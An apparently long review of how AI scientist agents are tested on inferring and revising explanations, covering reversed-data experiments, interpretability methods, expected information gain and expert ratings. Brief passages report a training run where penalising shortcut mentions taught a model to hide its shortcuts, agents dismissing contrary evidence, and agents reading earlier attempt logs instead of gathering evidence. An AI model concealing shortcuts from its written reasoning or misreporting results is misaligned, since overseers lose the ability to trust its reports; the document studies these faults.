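(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92

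So a well-informed agent should keep its answer about the gene, but to do so it must conclude that the file is almost certainly faulty, which it had thought only 1 per cent likely. An inattentive agent would also keep its answer, but without changing its mind about the file.

Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the official answer never mentioned a conflict. They add that agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than average (67 per cent against 61 per cent).

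The first reply is good. The second is weaker than it looks, because the 67 per cent is an average over seven questions, on most of which agents followed the reversal either every time or never. Zhang and Li say that two of the seven allow a second valid analysis. Leaving those out raises the rate to 80 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the eleven questions about the activity of particular genes. Five questions are too few to be conclusive, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from reasoned distrust. The experiment with coded names doesn't help here either, because a careful biologist would also follow the data if the names were hidden, having no background knowledge to set against them.

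In at least one case the agent's distrust was justified. Zhang and Li had altered the data so that the activity of RHO, the gene for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, appeared in cones instead of rods. Sonnet 5 found RHO far more active in cones, decided that the cell labels were right and that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology. This was the best explanation of the file and the biology together, but the run counts as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy.

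Zhang and Li respond that the agents in such cases were selective, treating a measurement as an error only when it contradicted the answer they expected. Some selectivity is reasonable, since surprising data are more likely to be faulty. To show bias, a tester would have to put an equally obvious fault into a file that supports the expected answer and see whether the agent reports it.

Several other responses would separate reasoned distrust from inattention:

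| What the tester does | Reasoned distrust | Inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's report on the reversed file | It says that the data favour PAX7 and why it rejects them | It mentions no conflict |
| Asks how likely the file is to be faulty | The probability is much higher than for the original file | The probability is about the same |
| Gives it time to investigate | It checks other endothelial genes, or finds that PECAM1 now has PAX7's usual pattern | It runs no further checks |
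| Adds independent datasets that agree with the reversed one | It eventually changes its answer | It keeps its answer |

Many of the actual runs fit neither column. The agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13 per cent of the runs where they kept the official answer after a reversal, compared with 84 per cent of the runs where they followed the reversal. When they kept the official answer, they had apparently detected that something was wrong but neither explained it nor acted on it. This is as bad as inattention for a user who reads only the final answer, but it is a different fault for a developer to correct, and probably an easier one.

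### What written reasoning can add

The PECAM1 agent's output included an admission that it had answered by elimination. Such an admission is stronger evidence of how a model reached its answer than a derivation is, because a model that had memorized the answer could also produce the derivation. But training can remove such admissions, and this evidence is then no longer available.

In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the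 model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

These were shortcuts rather than explanations, but the same risk applies to explanations. If developers penalised a model for writing "I chose this by elimination", it might learn to omit the sentence while still choosing by elimination. If they rewarded it for a well-organised comparison of hypotheses, it might write the comparison without doing the reasoning. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so a tester should read the written reasoning but not assume that a model took no shortcut because it mentions none. The same caution applies to AbductionBench's ratings of written steps.

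### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it calculates at each layer while processing a text. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) distinguishes two methods. In *probing*, researchers train a small second model to read a piece of information from the hidden states. If a probe detected the practical joke in the kitchen case, that would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model once with the sealed jar in the story and once without, copy a hidden state from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes from the snack to the joke.

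*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that patching works best when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. It also warns that a patch may carry over several pieces of information at once, or put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. Zhang and Li's original and reversed files differ in a controlled way, so testers with access to a model's hidden states could use such pairs for patching too.

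A model's hidden states may contain a better answer than the one it writes. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) had a model reason step by step through a question, then copied single hidden states from that run into another run where the model had to answer at once. The model then sometimes gave the right answer even though its written reasoning had failed. As a control, the experimenters replaced the direction of the copied state with noise. Success fell from 100 per cent to 20.7 per cent for LLaMA 3.1 8B, so most of the effect depended on what the state contained, though about a fifth of the successes did not. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same method and also includes states from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, since these can still recover the right one. If this holds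 for explanations too, a model that names the burglar may have represented the neighbour with the spare key but failed to use that explanation, in which case counting its written candidates would underestimate what it can generate.

Little of this work concerns abduction itself. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses the closest case, which is medical. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, Claude internally represented both preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, and a rival diagnosis before recommending what to ask the patient next. When researchers suppressed the representation of preeclampsia, Claude changed its recommendation to one that suited the rival diagnosis.

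This is the kind of evidence needed to show that a model compares rival explanations internally, since the model represented more than one candidate and altering one of them changed what it did. But it is a single case, and it doesn't show why the model favored preeclampsia. The reason may be that preeclampsia explained more of the symptoms, or only that the symptoms were more strongly associated with it in the training text. Researchers could test this by varying how much each diagnosis explains while keeping the associations as equal as possible, and measuring whether the internal representations change accordingly.

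Failing to find such a comparison would be hard to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a language model's answer comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some much more reliable than others, and that several different combinations of them may each be enough to produce it. Suppressing one mechanism might therefore leave the answer unchanged, even if that mechanism had been comparing explanations, because others could still produce the same answer. The model might also make a sound comparison but have its answer determined by a cruder mechanism, such as one that repeats the name that most often appeared beside "endothelial" in training.

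## Testing how models revise explanations and choose the next experiment

Zhang and Li gave each version of their data to a fresh agent. In research, however, contrary evidence usually turns up after an investigator has accepted an explanation, as the sealed jar did for the tenant. IBE yields only the best explanation available at the time, so a reasoner who never gave up an explanation would keep every mistake from the first comparison.

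### What a tester should record

To test revision, a tester needs to know the model's first hypothesis, which results would count against it, and how the model responded to any such result. The model should name those results in advance, because afterwards it can make almost any result fit the hypothesis. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that trained scientists ask "what would the evidence look like if my hypothesis were wrong?" even when they like a result, and that people without training seldom do.

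Giving up the hypothesis isn't always the right response. If the suspected house-mate denies having been up, the tenant could suspect another house-mate, drop the snack story or doubt the denial. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly notes that a surprising result in research may cast doubt on one parameter, a mechanism, a whole theory, the experimental method or the source of the data. A tester should therefore record which belief the model changed.

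The same paper recommends recording how well each hypothesis predicted the result, since posteriors alone can hide a bad lot. Suppose three initially equally probable hypotheses gave the result chances of 1, 1 and 2 in 1,000. Bayes' rule turns these into posteriors of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, which look unremarkable even though the result was very unlikely under all three hypotheses.

### Choosing a test by expected information gain

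A model also has to decide what evidence to look for next. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that we value an experiment by how much it should reduce our uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each hypothesis. The *expected information gain* of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible result r weighted by its probability:

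gain = H(before) − Σ P(r) × H(after r)

Suppose the tenant thinks a snack, a practical joke by a house-mate, a burglar and a neighbour with a key are equally likely. The entropy is then 2 bits. Suppose also that each story predicts the result of each test with certainty:

| Test | How the stories divide | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone enter the house in the night? | Burglar and neighbour say yes, snack and joke say no | 1 bit |
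| Is the jam still sealed? | Joke says yes, the other three say no | 0.81 bits |
| Was anyone in the kitchen overnight? | All four say yes | 0 bits |

The question about entry always leaves two stories, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so its gain is 1 bit. The jam test identifies the right story one time in four and otherwise leaves three, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Its gain is therefore 2 − ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits. Two tests that each halve the list always find the answer, while checking one story at a time takes 2.25 tests on average and sometimes three, though it may seem more decisive because the first test can end the inquiry.

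The calculation changes if a test is unreliable. If the tenant learns about entry from a door sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the gain falls to 0.53 bits and the jam becomes the better choice. The formula also omits cost, which matters too.

A tester can score a model by comparing the expected gain of the test it chose with that of the best test available. This gives credit for ruling out a rival explanation, which AbductionBench's labels of "relevant" and "irrelevant" questions might not. However, the score depends on the list of hypotheses. All four stories predict that someone was in the kitchen, so checking whether anyone was there has no expected gain. But if a reliable motion sensor had recorded nobody all night, the tenant would learn that the whole list was wrong. Test cases should include a few such surprises to show whether the model looks for a new explanation or picks the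 least bad of the old ones.

### Reasoning traces from eight scientific domains

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents handle evidence, using more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. In four domains, the agent mostly had to carry out a procedure: simulating molecules, modeling catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict material properties, or operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning a chemical synthesis, required more strategy. In the other three, the agent had to discover something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor network. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each was tested in two simple scaffolds (software that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results).

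To study the reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each of 626 traces, the written records of single runs, into a graph. Claude labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, and drew arrows between them, such as from a hypothesis to its test or from a result to the judgement it informed. The researchers then searched the graphs for predefined patterns. They counted a hypothesis with no arrow to a test as an untested claim, and a result that informed nothing as ignored evidence.

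Agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces and made untested claims in 53 per cent. They revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26 per cent of traces, and used several independent tests to assess one hypothesis in 7 per cent.

In one trace, Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated that ester's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed a signal from only three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. In another trace, the agent obtained a list of 20 candidate structures that included the right one, then guessed structures one by one without consulting the list.

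The models differed considerably:

| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| Never revised any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

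The figure for ignored evidence sounds worse than it is, because a trace counts towards it if the agent left even one result unused. An agent that overlooked 5 per cent of its results at random would miss at least one in 64 per cent of traces with 20 results each. The coding rules also counted everything a tool returned as evidence, even a list of files. This may be why the rate was higher in the procedural domains (82 per cent) than in the three where the agent had to discover something (60 per cent).

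The 26 per cent figure for revision is a share of all traces, including those in which no evidence contradicted a hypothesis. It does not measure how often a refutation led to a revision. Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in 41 per cent of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23 per cent, so it seems to have responded to contrary evidence fairly often, though far from always.

The coder was also one of the three models under study. It was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and each missing arrow could make a result look ignored. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of the coder's labels. But they marked nearly every label "correct", so they would have agreed with one another most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for this, was only 0.07 between the experts, while a correction designed for such lopsided data gave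 0.85. The check is good evidence that most labels were acceptable, but it only weakly supports the idea that the experts could reliably pick out the bad ones.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried to improve the agents by starting them off with steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough in the procedural domains. For spectra, ions and syntheses, the agents improved only when given nearly the whole run. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5 per cent of the variation in success that their statistical model explained. They concluded that the problem is in the models and that better scaffolds alone won't fix it. However, neither of their scaffolds prompted the agent to keep track of its hypotheses.

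### Whether later models revise more

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. The closest thing to a replication is *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), which applied a similar coding scheme to a GPT-5.5 agent. The agent had to work out which crystal structures a simulation program favours for a family of compounds, and why. It planned its work, carried out the plan and planned again. Over three runs, 83 per cent of its coded steps were tests and none explicitly updated a belief. The agent therefore didn't write down any changes in its confidence, though its confidence may still have changed.

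A narrower measure gives a lower rate of failure. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, counted only cases in which an agent recognised conflicting evidence and still kept its hypothesis. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small model, did this in 15.7 per cent of 243 runs on NewtonBench, a set of problems with altered physical laws. Agents given long research tasks also show this fault. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 64 submissions from nine agents, which found that agents repeatedly checked their own work too leniently, sometimes by accepting a result despite contrary evidence.

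### Whether a poor process spoils a good result

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude from their traces that the process behind a result determines whether it is justified, so an agent that ignores contrary evidence has no justified conclusion even when it is correct. Reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. We are justified in believing a good thermometer, for example, even though it doesn't weigh evidence. On this view, we would also be justified in believing the next answer from an agent that had been right 99 times in 100, even if its traces showed poor reasoning.

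Some of the study's results support the reliabilist. The best agents came close to a perfect score on the guided versions of molecular simulation and surface construction, even though the procedural domains had the highest rate of ignored evidence. Sonnet 4.5 performed best overall but ignored evidence in more traces than the other two models. Revision is a better guide to performance, since Sonnet 4.5 also revised most often, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

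On the harder problems, a reliabilist wouldn't trust the agents either. No agent reached 60 per cent on the broadest versions of the ion and spectrum tasks, and the chance of succeeding on all of four to six attempts was below 5 per cent.

The dispute matters more for an agent with a good record, because we have to ask which kinds of problems the record covers. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave a Claude agent data from simulated worlds with altered laws, such as one in which gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. An agent that recalled Newton's law would have an excellent record in ordinary worlds and fail in this one. The agent found the altered law in 5 of 20 trials. It also succeeded in both trials with familiar laws, but two trials are too few for a comparison. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials.

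The accuracy of the agent's predictions was not a reliable guide to whether it had found the right law. In the trials with an altered law of air resistance, all five of its proposed laws predicted new motions within the permitted error, but only one was right. In one of these trials, resistance grew with speed to the power of 1.6. The agent's own analysis put the exponent at about 1.54, but it reported the familiar linear law because that was simpler, and its predictions were still accurate enough to pass. In the gravity trials, the agent found the right exponent four times out of five, but only one of its laws predicted well enough, perhaps because small errors build up over many orbits.

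So a good record can justify trust in an agent's predictions without justifying trust in its explanations. Reliability seems to be enough when we can measure it on the same kind of problem and the same kind of claim. Otherwise, how the agent treated contrary evidence is one of the few things we can judge it by. Ríos-García and colleagues also make a similar but more modest point, that nobody knows how reliable such an agent will be on new problems.

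### TasteVal: better experiments than the experts'

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, a "Researcher", either a model or one of 24 recruited experts, chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The same "Coder", Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code in every attempt. Each Researcher could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. The standard of comparison was the best expert attempt on each task.

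The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the experts' best attempt takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the ratio.

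Differences between the models tested can explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that agents ignore evidence and seldom revise. Claude Opus 4.5, which like Sonnet 4.5 dates from late 2025, was only 0.14 times as efficient as the experts on four of the TasteVal tasks. Models of that generation did badly on both tests, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that efficiency has doubled about every three months since.

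TasteVal also requires less explanation. After an experiment, the Researcher could see its solution's score on validation data, so it could keep whatever raised the score and drop whatever lowered it without knowing why. An agent trying to identify a molecule has no running score, so it has to work out how a result bears on each candidate.

The transcripts suggest that some of the old weaknesses remain. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much a score varied when nothing had changed, and later disregarded any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the stronger models, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

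When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. This fits the idea that the models rely on a clear score, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores.

In a variant that bears directly on revision, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. The model then often predicted numerical results before an experiment and listed the conditions under which it would stop it. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, though the interval around that estimate includes no improvement.

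### Systems that force revision or refutation

Several groups have built scaffolds that do what the two scaffolds in the traces study did not. Takahara and Mizoguchi gave their agent a register that assigns each hypothesis a probability. The agent can change a probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as sound, and it can declare a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. With the register, GPT-5.5 regularly updated its beliefs on evidence. Some of the contrast with the traces study is automatic, because any evidence that moved a probability in the register counted as a belief update. The register makes the agent's reasoning much easier to inspect, but the experiment doesn't show that its conclusions became more accurate. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5, which may mean that the agent's confidence was well founded or that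 it didn't test the hypotheses it favoured hard enough.

Yu and colleagues did measure accuracy. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses, checks each against all the evidence so far, and makes the agent review the tree before it submits an answer. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with Popper, a system that runs experiments designed to refute the agent's current hypothesis. These are the percentages of laws each found:

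| Problems and model | Ordinary agent | Popper | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered physical laws, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Altered physical laws, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Altered physical laws, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Enzyme reactions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Enzyme reactions, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 87.7 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
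| Enzyme reactions, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

Forced refutation helped in three settings, made little or no difference in two and made results clearly worse in one. The harm may have come from badly designed tests, which can count against a true hypothesis. EpiCompass helped in all six settings. On the altered laws, it also cut the share of runs in which Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite kept a hypothesis despite recognising evidence against it from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent, or from about 38 runs to 23. So a scaffold can reduce the failure to revise, although results from two simple scaffolds had suggested otherwise, but more than half of the failures remained.

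Better predictions didn't always come with better explanations. On a third set of problems, which used simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, EpiCompass cut Gemini-3.7-Flash's prediction error to a tenth, but the score for its written explanations fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want any claim that an agent draws from existing data to be published only after an attempt to refute it. To show why, they told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no connection. Both agents succeeded using the same national health survey, by making different but defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for.

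The two findings conflict less than they appear to. For every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, one agent estimated a symptom score 0.045 points lower. The other estimated a score 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The supposedly negative result was just too imprecise to detect such a small effect. A critic told to attack both claims ought to notice this, but further analysis of the same survey couldn't show whether vitamin D affects mood. That requires an experiment, as Fa and Culjak argue.

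Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, built the choice of experiment into the system. Their agent keeps several rival causal models of a simulated world, writes down what each predicts, and runs the experiment on which the predictions differ most. This follows the same reasoning as expected information gain. It then revises the models that failed and rejects any revision that contradicts earlier results. On the worlds with unfamiliar physics, these were the scores for GPT-5.5's explanations:

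| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system, six rival models | 75.1% |
| Four rival models | 74.9% |
| One model at a time | 63.3% |
| Six models, but experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |
| Ordinary agent | 51.6% |

Keeping rival explanations added about 12 points, and choosing experiments that distinguish them added about 28. With random experiments, an agent using the system did slightly worse than one without it, so a list of rivals seems to help little unless the agent also looks for evidence that would distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues tested the system only in simulations, where an agent can run many experiments. In a laboratory that can run only a few, choosing the right one would matter more, but the agent would also find it harder to tell a failed prediction from a failed measurement.

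## Judging hypotheses in scientific research, where no answer key exists

Zhao and colleagues could score their agent's explanations because they knew the laws of the simulated worlds. A biologist who asks a model why a tumour has stopped responding to a drug doesn't know the answer, so nobody can calculate coverage or check whether the model picked the true explanation from its list. Some of the earlier tests still work, since a tester can reverse the data or pad an explanation without knowing the truth. But those tests don't show whether a new hypothesis is true or worth testing in a laboratory.

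Researchers use three substitutes for an answer key:

| Substitute | What it measures | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | How promising a hypothesis looks to specialists | Specialists' time | Specialists may prefer ideas like their own |
| Recovery of later findings | Whether the model proposes what researchers went on to find | A model that has never seen the finding | The training text or the question may give the finding away |
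| Laboratory tests | Whether a prediction comes true | Slow, expensive experiments | A false explanation can make a true prediction |

### Asking the experts

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses about their own research questions:

1. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post online before journal publication), mostly in biology and medicine.
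2. A language model extracted the puzzle that each paper addressed, the factual background and the authors' own hypotheses. A filter discarded cases in which the puzzle or background gave the hypothesis away.
3. Twenty-six models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and the background alone.
4. Each author who took part received five of these, as different from one another as possible, and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue.

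The survey had 6,749 participating scientists, 5,259 of whom supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings that passed the quality checks. Participants spent an average of 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,700 hours in total, but their ratings don't establish whether any of the hypotheses is true.

The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as much on its probability as on its feasibility or novelty. They also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable, and were more willing to pursue them despite finding them less novel.

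Some of this preference may be sound judgement. The raters had already studied their own hypotheses and written up the results, so they often had evidence for similar ones. The survey can't separate that from a liking for familiar ideas. It also doesn't show why frequently cited scientists were less willing to pursue the model's hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower on the other three scales. They may have been reacting to the source, since every rater knew that a model had written the hypotheses.

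Hiding the source would easily remove that problem. Alkan, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* that experts in blind reviews have often rated AI hypotheses as highly as human ones, or higher. Blinding doesn't make experts agree, though. Bao and colleagues compared reviewers' scores for 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers preferred the same paper of a pair 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

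LLM judges would save the scientists' time but are a poor replacement so far. Bao and colleagues gave three models the scientists' own instructions, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. The judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ones down sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. No scientist made that comparison blind, so we can't be sure the judge was wrong, but it may have favored the AI hypotheses because its training was similar to the generator's.

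Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on the ratings. For pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated higher 62 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the rating scale. They note that this beats the reviewers' 61 per cent, but that figure measures how often two people agreed about papers, whereas the model was predicting one person's ranking of hypotheses. The trained model has presumably also learned to rate familiar ideas as probable.

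*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) describes generating hypotheses as "largely solved" and choosing among plausible candidates as the harder problem in this field, which makes better judges important. In AbductionBench, by contrast, models were better at choosing explanations than producing them. Most of the conflict comes from different definitions of success. The first paper counts generation as successful if the candidates are fluent and suit the subject, while AbductionBench requires the correct explanation.

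By the stricter standard, hypothesis generation isn't solved, and scaffolds built for science don't reliably help. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), systems had to propose a mechanism for a set of observations. AutoDiscovery, one such scaffold, scored 27.5 per cent on the easy tasks and 27.1 per cent on the hard ones. Codex, a general coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47.1 per cent on the easy tasks and 35.8 per cent on the hard ones.

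### Recovering findings the model has not seen

A tester can put a model in the position of researchers who don't yet know the answer by using a finding made after the model's training data ends. The tester gives the model only what the researchers knew before the finding and checks whether the finding appears among the model's hypotheses.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents built on the Gemini model generate hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*, collaborators at Imperial College had discovered how certain bacterial genes involved in antimicrobial resistance spread, but had not yet published the mechanism when Co-Scientist independently proposed it. *A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026)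 adds that this was the system's top-ranked hypothesis and that the experiments behind the researchers' discovery had taken years.

Ranking the right mechanism first is much harder than including it somewhere in a long list. But this is only one case, and scientists who already know the answer may word the question in a way that hints at it. Their earlier papers may also contain parts of the answer. To find out how often the system succeeds, a tester would need many unpublished findings, with questions written by people who don't know the answers.

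#### Models that stop before a discovery

To test a model on an older discovery, researchers need one whose training data doesn't include that discovery. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text. They suggest testing whether it can arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's theory of computing machines (1936) or Carlson's method of photocopying (1942), but report no result yet.

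Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some New Deal laws, so later material must have got past the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence against one unless the model can recall events from before the cutoff. A model that remembers nothing would also answer wrongly.

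Another check measures how much a description of each year's events surprises the model, on the assumption that surprise will jump at the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tried this on a classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840. Surprise rose gradually, starting before 1840, partly because historians didn't compile the chronicles of the last years before the cutoff until later. It also rose in models trained on older text with other cutoffs, so the measure alone doesn't identify where the training text ends.

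If talkie failed to invent the photocopier, we would learn little about language models in general, because talkie is a weak model. It does worse than a twin that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text, even after they removed questions that made no sense in 1930. Given examples of computer programs, it can write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, and that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by generalising from data. A small model's failure to reach general relativity would fit that argument, but it would fit equally well if the model were simply too weak to do the physics.

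*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) offers artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative to Hassabis's test. If AI systems passed either test but still found no comparable new theory of the real world, their design might not be the only obstacle. The remaining theories of physics might be too complicated to find or impossible to test by experiment.

Some versions of the test need fewer resources. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, and even each model's vocabulary comes only from text available by that year. These models fill in missing words and don't write hypotheses, so a tester could at most use them to rank a later finding against its rivals. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) keeps the modern model and restates famous discoveries as puzzles without technical terms. The model may still recognise the discovery, just as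 GPT-4o may have recognised famous detective plots under new names.

Agents may also find the answer in their surroundings. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, had agents work out the rules of simulated worlds. When logs of earlier attempts were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of gathering new evidence.

Even a perfect version of this test measures agreement with what researchers came to accept. If a tester in the 1870s had used Darwin's theory of heredity as the correct answer, a model that proposed the chromosome theory would have scored zero.

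### Testing new hypotheses in the laboratory

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would kill a line of breast cancer cells without harming ordinary breast cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, all made up of drugs for other conditions, such as malaria or high cholesterol. The researchers found none of the pairs in the cancer literature.

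The researchers scored each pair by how much its effect exceeded that of its more effective drug alone. A positive score means that the pair worked better than either drug alone. GPT-4 also chose four control pairs, two positive (cancer drugs that should work) and two negative (drugs that should have no effect).

| Pair | Role | Score on cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole and atenolol | Hypothesis | 4.83 |
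| Simvastatin and disulfiram | Hypothesis | 3.29 |
| Dipyridamole and mebendazole | Hypothesis | 2.49 |
| Doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide | Positive control | 1.02 |
| The nine other proposed pairs | Hypotheses | 0.72 to −4.84 |
| Fulvestrant and palbociclib | Positive control | −2.59 |
| Allopurinol and omeprazole | Negative control | −3.85 |
| Diphenhydramine and cetirizine | Negative control | −9.25 |

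Three of GPT-4's 12 pairs beat both positive controls, and five had a positive score. Beating the controls is a limited test of synergy, because a treatment may work well with little synergy. One of the two controls had a negative score and did worse than nine of the 12 pairs.

The negative controls are also inconclusive. Both scored below zero, but so did seven of the 12 hypotheses. If we picked two of these 14 drug pairs at random, both would have negative scores about 40 per cent of the time. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested no randomly chosen pairs, so we don't know how often two ordinary drugs would have scored as well as the hypothesised pairs.

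They then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of the four new pairs had positive scores, compared with five of the 12 in the first round. GPT-4 may have learned from the results, but four pairs is a small sample, and three of them contained disulfiram, which had been the most toxic to the cancer cells on its own. Someone who combined the drugs that had worked best might have done equally well. When they asked for a third set, GPT-4 suggested a pair that had failed in the first round.

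#### A true prediction from a false explanation

GPT-4 gave a reason for each pair. It wrote that itraconazole, an antifungal drug, would disrupt the cancer cells' membranes. Itraconazole damages fungal membranes by blocking production of ergosterol, a substance human cells don't make. When the researchers asked about this separately, GPT-4 answered correctly. The pair containing itraconazole still scored highest in the first round.

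So the experiment tested the predictions but not the explanations. Testing IBE requires an experiment that would come out differently if the explanation were false. For example, GPT-4's explanation for pairing dipyridamole with mebendazole was that dipyridamole raises the level of a signalling molecule called cAMP, which helps mebendazole stop the cells dividing. A laboratory could replace dipyridamole with another drug that raises cAMP. If the benefit disappeared, that would be evidence against the explanation, even though the original pair still worked.

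#### Co-Scientist and Robin

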